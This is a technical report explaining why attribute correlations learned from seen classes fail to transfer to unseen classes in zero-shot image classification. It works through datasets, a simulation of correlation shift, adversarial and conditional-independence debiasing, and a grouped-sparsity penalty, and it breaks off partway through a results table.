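# Why attribute correlations learned in training fail to transfer to unseen classes in zero-shot learning

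## Attributes, class descriptions and correlations

In zero-shot learning, a system has to recognise classes it has no training examples of. An ordinary image classifier learns each class from labelled pictures, so adding okapis means collecting pictures of okapis. A zero-shot classifier works from a description of the okapi instead. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, built such descriptions out of attributes, which are nameable properties, such as "furry", "striped" or "has a hooked beak", that many classes can share. They used attributes because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object, and people have gathered labelled images for very few of them. A system can learn to detect stripes from pictures of tigers, and the same detector should then work on a striped animal that has no training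 pictures.

Recognizing unseen classes from their attributes often works less well than one would hope, partly because attributes tend to occur together. If most of the furry animals in the training pictures are also brown, a detector for "furry" can learn to respond partly to brownness, and it then makes mistakes on a new class that is furry and white, or brown and smooth.

### A class–attribute table and two ways to use it

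The descriptions usually take the form of a class–attribute table, with a row for each class and a column for each attribute. This is a small invented one:

| Class | Training images | Striped | Has hooves | Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Giant panda | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skunk | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three are seen classes. Zebra and skunk are unseen classes, for which the classifier has rows but no training images. From the seen classes, the system learns attribute detectors, the parts of the model that score whether an attribute is present in an image. At test time, it compares these scores with the rows. A donkey would have the same row as the horse here, so even perfect detectors could not tell the two apart. In the basic setting, every test image comes from an unseen class, so the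 system chooses only between zebra and skunk. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017), a large comparison of methods, recommends a more realistic test, generalised zero-shot learning, in which the image may come from any of the five classes.

Suppose the detectors look at a photograph and give a probability of 0.9 for stripes, 0.6 for hooves and 0.8 for black and white. Direct attribute prediction, the method of Lampert and colleagues, trains a separate detector for each attribute and multiplies the probabilities. Zebra gets 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. Skunk needs the hooves to be absent, so it gets 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.29. The full rule, as Xian and colleagues write it, also divides by how common each attribute value is among the training classes:

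$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $M$ the number of attributes and $a_m^c$ the entry for attribute $m$ in the row of class $c$. Only one seen class in three has hooves, so a predicted probability of 0.6 is strong evidence for hooves, while 0.4 for "no hooves" is below the prior of two thirds. Dividing each probability by its prior raises zebra's lead over skunk from 1.5:1 to 3:1.

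Multiplying treats the attributes as independent, which Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015) call "generally incorrect" in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule ranks them by how probable the detectors' outputs are for each class. That probability splits into the product above if the detectors' errors are unrelated among images of the same class and each detector's output depends only on its own attribute. Stripes and hooves could occur together in nearly every animal and the product would still be valid, as long as the stripe detector responded only to stripes. In practice, it is hard to train such a detector when attributes occur together in the training data.

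The other classic approach, linear compatibility, drops the separate detectors and trains the whole system to rank the right class first. In the version of Akata and colleagues the score of class $y$ for image $x$ is

$$F(x, y; W) = \theta(x)^\top W \varphi(y)$$

where $\theta(x)$ is a list of numerical image features, $\varphi(y)$ is the row of the class, and $W$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts. The first part, $\theta(x)^\top W$, amounts to a list of attribute scores. The class score is then a dot product: multiply each attribute score by the matching entry in the row, and add up. With the numbers above, zebra gets 2.3 and skunk 1.7.

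Zebra's row has a 1 wherever skunk's does, so skunk could never win if scores never fell below zero. Learned scores can be negative, which helps skunk, and so does dividing each row by its length (√3 for zebra, √2 for skunk). After this division zebra still wins, 1.33 to 1.20, but if the hooves score drops to 0.2, skunk wins, 1.20 to 1.10. In experiments by Akata and colleagues, dividing by length raised accuracy on bird photographs from 22.7% to 26.9%.

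They also compared the two approaches. Linear compatibility classified 48.5% of animal images correctly against 41.0% for direct attribute prediction, and 26.9% of bird images against 12.3%. But it was no better at detecting attributes, measured by how often a detector ranks an image with the attribute above an image without it (guessing gives 50%). Both methods scored 72.7% on animals, and on birds linear compatibility scored 59.4% against 64.8% for direct attribute prediction. So a system can get better at naming new classes while its "hooked beak" score becomes a less reliable sign of a hooked beak. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *Mutually Causal Semantic Distillation Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) both compute image features with much larger networks, but still use the dot product to pick the class.

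### Two kinds of correlation

"Correlated attributes" can mean two things, and mixing them up causes a fair amount of confusion.

Correlation across classes is the tendency of two attributes to belong to the same classes. It is a property of the class–attribute table, so computing it means comparing two columns and requires no images.

Within-class correlation is the tendency of two attributes, or of two detectors' errors, to occur together among images of one class. *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration* (Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra, 2026) gives the example of a bird photographed from the front, whose tail might not be visible. When the tail is hidden, the detectors for its shape and colour both lack visual evidence, so they tend to fail together, whatever the row for that species contains. Many datasets have attribute labels only for whole classes. Every image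 of a class then inherits the same row, so only the detectors' outputs can vary within the class.

The covariance of two attributes over images from several classes (their correlation before scaling) equals their average covariance within the classes plus the covariance of their class averages. A correlation computed over all the images therefore combines the two and does not show how much comes from each.

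In real class-attribute tables, attributes are strongly correlated across classes. Akata and colleagues compressed their tables with singular value decomposition, which replaces many overlapping columns with a few combined ones. Reducing the bird table from 312 columns to 25 caused no real loss of accuracy, while reducing the animal table from 85 to 25 lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. This is good evidence that the columns contain overlapping information, but it doesn't show whether any particular detector has confused two attributes.

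### "Furry" and "brown"

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, pose a small puzzle: which attribute do the first three of five pictures have that the last two lack? It could be "furry", but "brown", "has ears" and "land-dwelling" fit just as well. A learning algorithm faces the same ambiguity. An invented set of classes puts numbers on it:

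| | Furry and brown | Furry only | Brown only | Neither | Correlation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seen classes | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Six unseen classes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.33 |

The correlation is (both · neither − furry only · brown only)/√(furry · not furry · brown · not brown). This gives (16 − 1)/√(5·5·5·5) = 15/25 = 0.6 for the seen classes and (1 − 4)/√(3·3·3·3) = −3/9 ≈ −0.33 for the unseen classes.

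A detector that ignores fur and outputs "furry" for anything brown would be right on eight of the ten seen classes and two of the six unseen ones.

A real detector would pick up some fur texture too, so this is a caricature. But colour goes on being useful to it even then. Suppose a blurry picture shows a brown animal, and its texture is three times as likely for a smooth animal as for a furry one. Among the seen classes four brown classes in five are furry, so the odds start at 4 to 1 for fur, and the texture brings them down to 4 to 3. The best estimate is a 57% chance of fur. Among the unseen classes only one brown class in three is furry. The odds start at 1 to 2 and end at 1 to 6, a 14% chance. (This assumes equally many images per class, and texture evidence that does not depend on colour.)

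The 57% is correct for the seen classes. A detector that gave 14% would score worse on them in training, so training pushes the detector towards using colour. If the animal belongs to a class that is brown and smooth, direct attribute prediction will score a brown and furry class higher, by 0.57 to 0.43.

The training data contain two classes that are counterexamples, one furry but not brown and one brown but not furry. Together they make up a fifth of the classes. Whether that is enough for a model to learn the two attributes separately depends on how visible the fur is.

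Jayaraman and colleagues give two reasons why attributes are harder in this respect than whole objects. First, attributes overlap in space, so the same patch of an image can be brown, round and shiny at once, whereas each pixel belongs to only one object. Second, attributes can be combined in a great many ways. With $k$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^k$ possible combinations, and the training data contain only a fraction of the plausible ones. For 85 attributes, $2^k$ is about 4 × 10²⁵, while a table with 40 seen classes has at most 40 different rows.

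That comparison is a bit overstated, since most of those combinations describe no real animal. Counting pairs is perhaps fairer. Eighty-five attributes make 3,570 pairs, and a model has to learn how the attributes in each pair relate from the same 40 classes. If two attributes are unrelated in some large pool of classes, their correlation will typically differ from zero by about 0.16 among 40 classes drawn at random, and by about 0.33 among 10. So chance alone will make some pairs look correlated in the seen classes but not in the unseen ones.

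### Target shift and correlation shift

In *Addressing Target Shift in Zero-shot Learning using Grouped Adversarial Learning*, Chemmengath, Paul and colleagues borrow the term "target shift" from the study of changing data. Target shift occurs when the frequency of labels, or combinations of labels, changes while the appearance of each combination stays the same. If $\phi$ is a combination of attributes and $X$ is the image, $P(\phi)$ differs between seen and unseen classes but $P(X \mid \phi)$ does not.

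Correlation shift is the part of this that comes from a changed correlation. For two yes-or-no attributes the split is exact, because three numbers fix everything: the frequency of each attribute, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation $\rho$ between them. The share of classes that have both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, half the classes are furry and half are brown, among both the seen and the unseen classes. The formula therefore reduces to 0.25 + 0.25$\rho$, which gives 0.4 for the seen classes and 0.17 (one in six) for the unseen. Since the frequency of each attribute is the same in both groups, all of the target shift is correlation shift. If more of the unseen classes were furry but the correlation were the same, there would be target shift without correlation shift.

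The assumption that an attribute looks the same across classes is an idealisation. A mole's fur does not look much like a polar bear's, and if no seen class has a given combination of attributes, no training image shows what that combination looks like. The definition is still useful for distinguishing a detector that was never trained on this sort of fur from one that has learned to associate fur with colour.

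Chemmengath and colleagues write that attribute correlations are useful when the unseen classes keep them and harmful when they change. For example, animals with ears usually have eyes, so a detector that infers one from the other will work well wherever that holds.

In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) measured the correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" in two sets of object classes. It was 0.71 in the training set of twenty classes, where the wheels belonged to things like cars, buses, trains and motorbikes. It was 0.17 in a second set of twelve other classes, which included carriages. They trained detectors on the first set and ran them on the second, where the detectors' outputs for the two attributes correlated at 0.56, more than three times the true figure, so the detectors had evidently carried over much of the training correlation.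 These correlations were computed over individual objects, so they mix correlation across classes with correlation within them (a car with its wheels out of view counts too). The two sets also came from different sources, a recognition benchmark and Yahoo image search. I would be surprised if either of these factors accounted for the whole gap, but I can't rule it out from these figures.

### Four datasets and the standard split

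Most experiments on attributes use the same four image collections:

| Dataset | Images show | Images | Attributes | Seen / unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) | animals | 37,322 | 85 | 40 / 10 |
| aPY (Attribute Pascal and Yahoo) | everyday objects and animals | 15,339 | 64 | 20 / 12 |
| CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) | bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 150 / 50 |
| SUN (SUN Attribute) | scenes, such as markets and bridges | 14,340 | 102 | 645 / 72 |

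The attributes in AwA2 and CUB have different origins. AwA2 replaced the animal images of Lampert and colleagues, which had copyright problems, but kept their attribute table. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that distributes the data, traces that table to a 1991 psychology paper by Daniel Osherson and others. The table records how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal, rather than what a photograph shows. For CUB, annotators marked the attributes in every image, and averaging the marks gave each species a row of fractions. Of the two datasets, only CUB therefore has labels that vary within a class.

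aPY is the dataset from the wheel experiment. Farhadi and colleagues chose its twelve Yahoo classes to resemble the twenty Pascal classes but have different attribute correlations. For example, they included wolves to compare with dogs, and centaurs to compare with people and horses.

The datasets also differ in how much the seen classes help with recognizing the unseen ones. *CAST* (2026), a method for extending a trained classifier to classes it has only descriptions of, mostly reached 60–80% on AwA2's unseen classes and 22–36% on CUB's. The paper attributes this to unseen animals sharing broad attributes with the seen ones, while the fine distinctions between bird species are largely missing from the seen classes.

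A split is the division of classes into seen and unseen. In the early splits, some of the unseen classes had already been used to train the networks that supplied the image features. These networks were trained on ImageNet, a huge labelled collection. Xian and colleagues noticed that the thousand ImageNet classes used for this included six of the ten "unseen" animals, among them the chimpanzee and the leopard, and seven of aPY's twelve unseen classes. Accuracy was higher on the overlapping classes than on the rest. They drew up new splits of the same size with no such overlap, so aPY's unseen classes are no longer the twelve that Farhadi and colleagues had chosen for their different correlations. They called the old splits "standard" and their own "proposed", but theirs have since become the standard ones, and *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning*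 (2026) still uses them.

Xian and colleagues also established per-class accuracy as the standard metric. It is the share of first guesses that are correct, computed for each class and then averaged over classes. AwA2 has 1,645 pictures of horses and 100 of moles. A classifier that got every horse right and every mole wrong would be correct on 94% of those images, but its per-class accuracy would be 50%.

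On AwA2, changing the split lowered the accuracy of direct attribute prediction from 58.7% to 46.1%, and that of the linear compatibility method of Akata and colleagues from 80.3% to 62.5%. Some of the drop comes from losing the advantage ImageNet gave, and some may come from the new unseen animals being harder to classify. The totals do not separate the two effects.

These results have since been surpassed. Chen and colleagues report 79.1% on AwA2, 80.9% on CUB and 76.5% on SUN. They also test a plain modern network with only a layer of attribute scores added on top. On CUB it gets 76.8%, far above the 54.9% of the older linear method, but on AwA2 it gets 61.4%, about the same as that method in 2017. Chen and colleagues blame what they call attribute entanglement, the blending of colour, shape and texture into a single internal representation. To prevent it, their network sends different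 parts of the image to different specialised components. Their ablations switch off, one at a time, the router that assigns image patches to components and three extra terms in the training objective that keep the routing steady and spread out. These ablations test the network's design but do not vary the attribute correlations of the classes.

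## A simulation with two correlated attributes

The effect of a change in correlation is hard to isolate in real datasets because new classes differ from old ones in many ways at once. Chemmengath and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment on artificial data, in which the only difference between training and testing is how often two labels occur together.

Every example has two yes-or-no labels, a primary one ("furry") that the model has to predict and an auxiliary one ("brown"). Each label is present in half of the examples. The model gets ten numbers instead of an image. The first five depend only on the primary label and the last five only on the auxiliary label, and each includes random noise with a variance of 1. In the first five numbers, the average furry example is a distance of 1.5 from the average smooth one. The two groups therefore overlap, and the best classifier that uses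 only a label's own five numbers is right 77.3% of the time.

The two labels agree in 80% of the 1,000 training examples, which gives a correlation of 0.6, as in the furry and brown table. Each test set has 50,000 examples, and the correlation ranges from −1 to 1 across the test sets. Nothing else differs from the training data, so the simulation isolates correlation shift.

The simplest model compared is a logistic regression that predicts the primary label by converting a weighted sum of features into a probability. Its accuracy fell steadily as the correlation in the test data fell.

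### Why the detector uses colour

Chemmengath and colleagues report this result without deriving it, but the setup is simple enough to solve by hand. The following calculation is original to this report.

The first step is to replace each label's five features with a single score. Each fur feature differs by 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67 on average between furry and smooth examples. Adding the five and dividing by √5 gives a score that differs by 1.5 on average and still has a variance of 1. This loses no information about the label, because the remaining variation in the features is noise. With the midpoint at zero, the fur score $u$ averages +0.75 for furry examples and −0.75 for smooth ones. The colour score $v$ likewise averages +0.75 for brown examples and −0.75 for the others. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the sign of $u$ correctly indicates whether an example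 is furry with probability $\Phi(0.75)$ = 0.773, which matches the published figure.

Now let the detector output "furry" whenever $u + c \cdot v$ is positive. The weight $c$ measures how much it borrows from colour. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear rule, needs only a few quantities if the labels count as +1 and −1:

- The variance of each score is 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625.
- The covariance of the two scores is 0.75² × 0.6 = 0.3375.
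- The covariance of "furry" with $u$ is 0.75, and with $v$ it is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

Up to a common factor, the fitted weights are then

$$w_u = 1.5625 \times 0.75 - 0.3375 \times 0.45 = 1.02$$
$$w_v = 1.5625 \times 0.45 - 0.3375 \times 0.75 = 0.45$$

so $c$ = 0.45/1.02 ≈ 0.44. (Maximising accuracy directly gives 0.45, with no visible difference in accuracy.)

For example, an animal with $u$ = −0.2 and $v$ = 1.5 looks slightly more smooth than furry, and very brown. The sum is −0.2 + 0.44 × 1.5 = 0.46, so the detector outputs "furry".

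To get the accuracy, treat examples whose labels agree separately from those whose labels differ. When they agree, the colour score pushes the sum the right way, and when they differ it pushes the wrong way. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. At test correlation $\rho$ a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the examples agree, so the accuracy is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75(1+c)}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}\right)+\frac{1-\rho}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75(1-c)}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}\right)$$

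With $c$ = 0.44, the detector is right on 83.9% of the agreeing examples and 64.9% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 0.744 + 0.095$\rho$. That gives 80.1% at the training correlation of 0.6, 74.4% at zero and 68.7% at −0.6. A detector that ignores colour gets 77.3% at every correlation. The two detectors are equally accurate at $\rho$ = (0.7734 − 0.7440)/0.0947 ≈ 0.31, so using colour improves accuracy only when the test correlation is above that value.

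Borrowing already does harm when the correlation falls to half its training value. Borrowing gains 2.7 points if the correlation holds but loses 8.6 if the correlation reverses.

More training data would not help. With unlimited examples at correlation 0.6, the fitted weight converges to 0.44, and with only 1,000 examples it varies around that value by roughly 0.05.

What does matter is the noise. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study a very similar pair of features. They propose whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between features and gives them all the same variance, as a step before fitting a classifier. In the case they solve, the ratio of the two weights after whitening tends to

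$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance on a scale that puts the label averages at ±1, and where the two features have equal scale. On that scale the noise here is 1/0.75² = 1.78, and the formula gives 0.44 again. If the averages were 3 apart instead of 1.5, it would give 0.25, and at 6 apart 0.09. So a detector with clear evidence of fur has little use for colour. Whitening worked very well in their own simulation, but the noise there was tiny ($\sigma$ = 0.1), and the formula gives about 0.02. It would not do much for the noisier data of Chemmengath and colleagues.

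A penalty on large weights can also cause this kind of error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses a linear model that learns a spurious correlation only when such a penalty is added to plain regression. In the two-score example, noisy features cause the error without a penalty.

Transfer is considerably worse when the auxiliary attribute is easier to see. Suppose the colour averages are 3 apart and the fur averages are still 1.5 apart. The same least-squares steps change $c$ only slightly, to 0.49, but the colour score now varies twice as much with its label. The accuracy is 82.8% at a correlation of 0.6, 70.7% at zero and 58.5% at −0.6. When fur and colour disagree, the detector is barely better than chance. This case is perhaps closer to real animals, because blurring an image removes fur texture but not colour.

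Two detectors that each use the other's cue also produce correlated scores. In the original setup, if the "brown" detector uses the fur cue as much as the "fur" detector uses the brown cue, their scores correlate at 2$c$/(1 + $c^2$) = 0.74, even on a test set where the labels are unrelated. This could explain some of the excess correlation between Farhadi and colleagues' "wheel" and "metallic" detectors.

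### Training against the auxiliary label

The remedy that Chemmengath and colleagues tested is adversarial training. The model has an encoder $h$, which turns the features into an internal representation, and two predictors that read it. The first, $f_1$, predicts the primary label $\phi_1$. The second, $f_2$, is the adversary and predicts the auxiliary label $\phi_2$. Training looks for an encoder that lets the first predictor succeed and makes the adversary fail:

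$$\min_{f_1,\,h}\;\max_{f_2}\;\sum_{i}\;\ell\big(f_1(h(x_i)),\phi_1(x_i)\big)-\lambda\,\ell\big(f_2(h(x_i)),\phi_2(x_i)\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when a prediction is bad. Because the adversary's loss has a minus sign in front, maximising the expression over $f_2$ makes the adversary as accurate as possible. The encoder is trained to minimise the expression, which pushes the adversary's loss up, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that loss relative to the first predictor's. A detector for the auxiliary label needs a second model with the roles swapped.

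Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to train such a model. They wanted to carry a classifier over from one image collection to another, and their adversary guessed which collection an image came from. Neural networks learn by passing gradients backwards, which tell each layer how to change its weights to reduce the loss. Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. It leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −$\lambda$ on the way back. In each training step, both predictors update their weights to reduce their own losses, while the encoder's weights $\theta_h$ change by

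$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h-\mu\left(\frac{\partial \ell_1}{\partial \theta_h}-\lambda\frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial \theta_h}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the step size, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the losses of the first predictor and the adversary.

In the simulation, the encoder had two linear units, and $\lambda$ took the values 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. As $\lambda$ rose, the weights on the five auxiliary features shrank. With $\lambda$ = 1, accuracy depended much less on the test correlation than with logistic regression, and this setting worked best on an uncorrelated test set. A larger $\lambda$ suited test correlations near −0.5. At larger values, the auxiliary weights turned negative, so brownness counted as evidence against fur. Chemmengath and colleagues point out that the model had then learned an opposite correlation that was absent from the training data. Some of these models were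 more accurate on shifted test data than on data with the training correlation.

### Overcorrection

The two-score example gives one reason (again derived here) why a method for removing a correlation can introduce the reverse one. Suppose the detector already ignores colour, so $c$ = 0. The fur score alone still predicts brownness, because most furry training examples are brown. An adversary that uses only the sign of $u$ predicts colour correctly for 0.8 × 0.773 + 0.2 × 0.227 = 66% of training examples. The encoder can still lower its objective by subtracting some of the colour score, which brings the adversary's accuracy down towards 50%.

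The covariance between the detector's score and the auxiliary label is 0.75$\rho$ + 0.75$c$, which is zero only at $c$ = −$\rho$, here −0.6. According to Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, zero covariance is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can predict the label. Their method removes a label from a representation while keeping its covariance with the main label. But they prove that all linear removal methods of this type lead to the same predictions if a classifier is refit without a penalty on its weights. With only two scores, every such method leaves only the direction $u$ − 0.6$v$.

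Intermediate values of $\lambda$ need two simplifications: squared error in place of the logistic loss, and an encoder that outputs a single number. The best $c$ then maximises the squared correlation of the score with "furry" minus $\lambda$ times its squared correlation with "brown". Up to a constant factor this is

$$\frac{(1+c\rho)^2-\lambda(\rho+c)^2}{1.5625\,(1+c^2)+1.125\,c\rho}$$

with $\rho$ = 0.6, the training correlation. The resulting weights and accuracies are:

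| $\lambda$ | Weight $c$ on colour | Accuracy at $\rho$ = 0.6 | At $\rho$ = 0 | At $\rho$ = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 0.44 | 80.1% | 74.4% | 68.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 78.7% | 77.1% | 75.4% |
| 0.74 | 0 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| 1 | −0.11 | 75.7% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| 2 | −0.33 | 71.2% | 75.6% | 79.9% |
| 3 | −0.42 | 69.2% | 74.6% | 80.1% |
| Very large | −0.6 | 65.1% | 72.5% | 79.9% |

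This fits what Chemmengath and colleagues saw. With $\lambda$ = 1, the detector's performance barely changes with the correlation and is close to the best possible at zero correlation. Larger values of $\lambda$ help only when the correlation reverses. The detector in the last row does worse on uncorrelated data than the one with no adversary.

$\lambda$ = 1 works here because two opposite errors happen to balance. In the simplified model, they cancel exactly at $\lambda$ = 1/(1 + 0.5625(1 − $\rho^2$)) = 0.74. If both pairs of averages were 3 apart, they would cancel at 0.41. Different pairs of attributes therefore need different values of $\lambda$, depending on how strongly the attributes correlate and how visible they are.

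Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found related failures in text classifiers. They started with a classifier that did not use the unwanted label and applied a removal method that repeatedly deletes whatever direction best predicts that label. Afterwards, the classifier either used the label or was less accurate at its main task. Adversarial training often left about as much of the unwanted information in place as ordinary training did. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a new classifier trained afterwards recovered the supposedly removed attributes. An adversary can fail to predict an attribute because the adversary is weak, so its failure does not show that the information is gone.

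### Independence among examples with the same label

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, trace overcorrection to the goal of making attribute detectors independent. If two attributes correlate in the training data, accurate detectors for them must correlate too, so forcing the detectors to be independent makes at least one of them less accurate. They propose conditional independence instead, which requires the two detectors' representations to be unrelated only among examples that share the same value of an attribute.

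In the fur and colour example, this condition gives the right weight, $c$ = 0. Among furry animals, the fur score varies only because of its own noise, which is unrelated to colour, so a detector with $c$ = 0 meets the condition. Any other weight adds the colour score's noise to the fur detector, which makes the two detectors correlate even among furry animals.

Funke and colleagues compared the three goals on two continuous attributes with a training correlation of 0.8:

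| Training goal | Weight on own feature | Weight on other feature | Variance explained at correlation 0.8 | At correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction and independence | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction and conditional independence | 1 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Conditional independence loses one point where the correlation holds and gains 3.3 where it disappears. More complicated models again use an adversary, this time trained to tell real representations from shuffled ones. The shuffling takes examples with the same value of one attribute and shuffles the parts of the representation that belong to the other attributes. On a set of face photographs chosen so that most men smiled and most women did not, ordinary training failed on 49% of the unsmiling men, and the conditional version failed on 25%.

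The method needs labels for the attributes and requires more resources as the number of attributes grows. Researchers still use both approaches. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) includes ordinary and conditional adversaries among its baselines. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) removes correlations between disease and demographic features separately within each disease class, so that it does not penalise real differences between diseases.

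If the test correlation is known, using it still gives higher accuracy than ignoring it. At a test correlation of −0.6, the ideal weight is −0.44, which gives 80.1% accuracy, the same as +0.44 gives at +0.6. Negative weights help in this case, although they reduce accuracy on uncorrelated data. If the detector could always use the ideal weight, its accuracy would rise from 77.3% at zero correlation to 85.6% at either extreme.

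Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, found this U shape on coloured digits and chest X-rays. Their method trains a model to predict both labels together, then estimates from unlabelled test images how common each combination has become and reweights the predictions to match. The ordinary model got worse as the correlation moved away from its training value. Models trained to ignore the correlation performed about the same throughout, and the adapted models did better than those. A basic zero-shot classifier has no unlabelled test images to learn from, but it does have the class–attribute table.

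### Simplifications

The simulation has no classes and draws each example separately, so 1,000 training examples give 1,000 independent observations of how the labels combine. About 200 of them are counterexamples. In AwA2, all photographs of a class share the same labels, so the 40 seen classes give only 40 such observations.

The simulation also has only two attributes. A detector for one of AwA2's 85 attributes could rely on cues for any of the other 84, and using one adversary for each would require choosing 84 values of $\lambda$. Chemmengath and colleagues deal with this by grouping the attributes.

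The simulated features are also easier to separate than real ones. Five depend on fur and five on colour, so a linear model can ignore colour by setting five weights to zero. In a photograph the two overlap, and a network has to learn features that separate them. The models here are also linear, although the ideal detector is not. Knowing for certain that a training animal is brown should multiply the odds of fur by at most four, but a linear model keeps raising the odds as the colour score increases.

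Finally, furry examples look the same in training and testing in this simulation. If fur in the new classes were only half as distinct, with averages of ±0.375, the accuracy of a detector that ignored colour would fall from 77.3% to 64.6%, whatever the correlation between the labels.

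## Learning "furry" from animals that are mostly brown

In the simulation, a detector could ignore colour by setting five weights to zero. In 2014, Jayaraman and colleagues tried to achieve a similar separation in detectors for real photographs. They trained all the detectors together, with a penalty that discouraged the "furry" and "brown" detectors from relying on the same image features.

Besides the usual labels, the method needs someone to sort the attributes into groups by meaning. "Brown" and "grey" might go into a colour group, and "furry" and "hairless" into a texture group. The penalty lets attributes in the same group share features but discourages sharing across groups.

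### A penalty that depends on groups

Each detector is a logistic regression, as in the simulation. Let $w_{dm}$ be the weight that the detector for attribute $m$ gives to image feature $d$. Training minimises the prediction loss of all the detectors plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on these weights. The new penalty combines two older ones:

$$\text{lasso: } \sum_{d}\sum_{m}|w_{dm}| \qquad\qquad \text{all-sharing: } \sum_{d}\sqrt{\sum_{m}w_{dm}^2}$$

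The lasso adds up the sizes of all the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero and leaves each detector with only a few features. For each feature, the all-sharing penalty combines the weights from every detector into a single length, then adds up the lengths. Once one detector uses a feature, using it in the others adds little to the penalty, so the detectors tend to use the same features.

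Jayaraman and colleagues apply the all-sharing rule within each group and the lasso rule between groups:

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\;\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sqrt{\sum_{m\in S_g}w_{dm}^2}$$

Here $D$ is the number of features, $G$ the number of groups and $S_g$ the set of attributes in group $g$. If all the attributes are in one group, the penalty is the all-sharing penalty. If each attribute has its own group, each square root contains a single squared weight, and since $\sqrt{w^2}=|w|$, the penalty becomes the lasso.

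The difference shows up when two detectors use the same feature, each with a weight of 1:

| Detectors | Lasso | All-sharing | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Furry" and "hairless" (same group) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| "Furry" and "brown" (different groups) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

Suppose three texture detectors, including "furry", each give the same texture feature a weight of 1. The penalty for that feature is √3, and raising the "furry" weight slightly adds 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 per unit. For a colour feature that no other texture detector uses, raising the "furry" weight from zero adds 1 per unit. So the colour feature has to reduce the prediction loss about 1.7 times as much to be worth using. Under the lasso, both would add 1 per unit.

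Jayaraman and colleagues' description of this as competition between groups for features is a little misleading. The prediction loss and the penalty are both sums with a separate part for each group, so for a given $\lambda$ the "furry" detector comes out the same whether or not anyone trains a "brown" detector beside it. The other texture attributes pull "furry" towards texture. The penalty therefore can't do much if colour predicts all the texture attributes equally well, because the whole texture group can then use colour features with little penalty.

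The penalty can also only select from the features provided. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore used histograms of colour, texture and edge direction, many from separate windows of the image, and compressed each histogram on its own to avoid mixing them. For the birds, they placed the windows on 15 hand-marked body parts.

### Testing on new classes and on exceptions

The experiments used AwA (the original version of AwA2), CUB and aPY. AwA's 85 attributes came in 9 ready-made groups, and CUB's 312 came in 28. aPY had no groups, so Jayaraman and colleagues sorted 25 of its 64 attributes into three groups and called this version aPY-25. For CUB, they made their own random split of 100 seen and 100 unseen species.

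They trained the detectors on 60% of the images of the seen classes and tested them on three sets of images. The unseen set contains images of new classes, and the all-seen set contains other images of the training classes. The hard-seen set contains only those images of the training classes that contradict their class's label for the attribute, such as an albino elephant for "grey" or a cat with hidden ears for "ears". AwA has no hard-seen set, because all its images take their attribute labels from their class.

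The score is average precision. It ranks the test images by the detector's output and is 1 if all the images with the attribute come first. Random ranking scores roughly the share of images that have the attribute. Since that share varies between test sets, it is safer to compare methods on one set than to compare one set with another. These are the averages over attributes, where "standard" means a separate logistic regression for each attribute:

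| Test images | Standard | Lasso | All-sharing | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA, unseen | 0.537 | 0.527 | 0.538 | 0.550 |
| AwA, all-seen | 0.669 | 0.618 | 0.602 | 0.648 |
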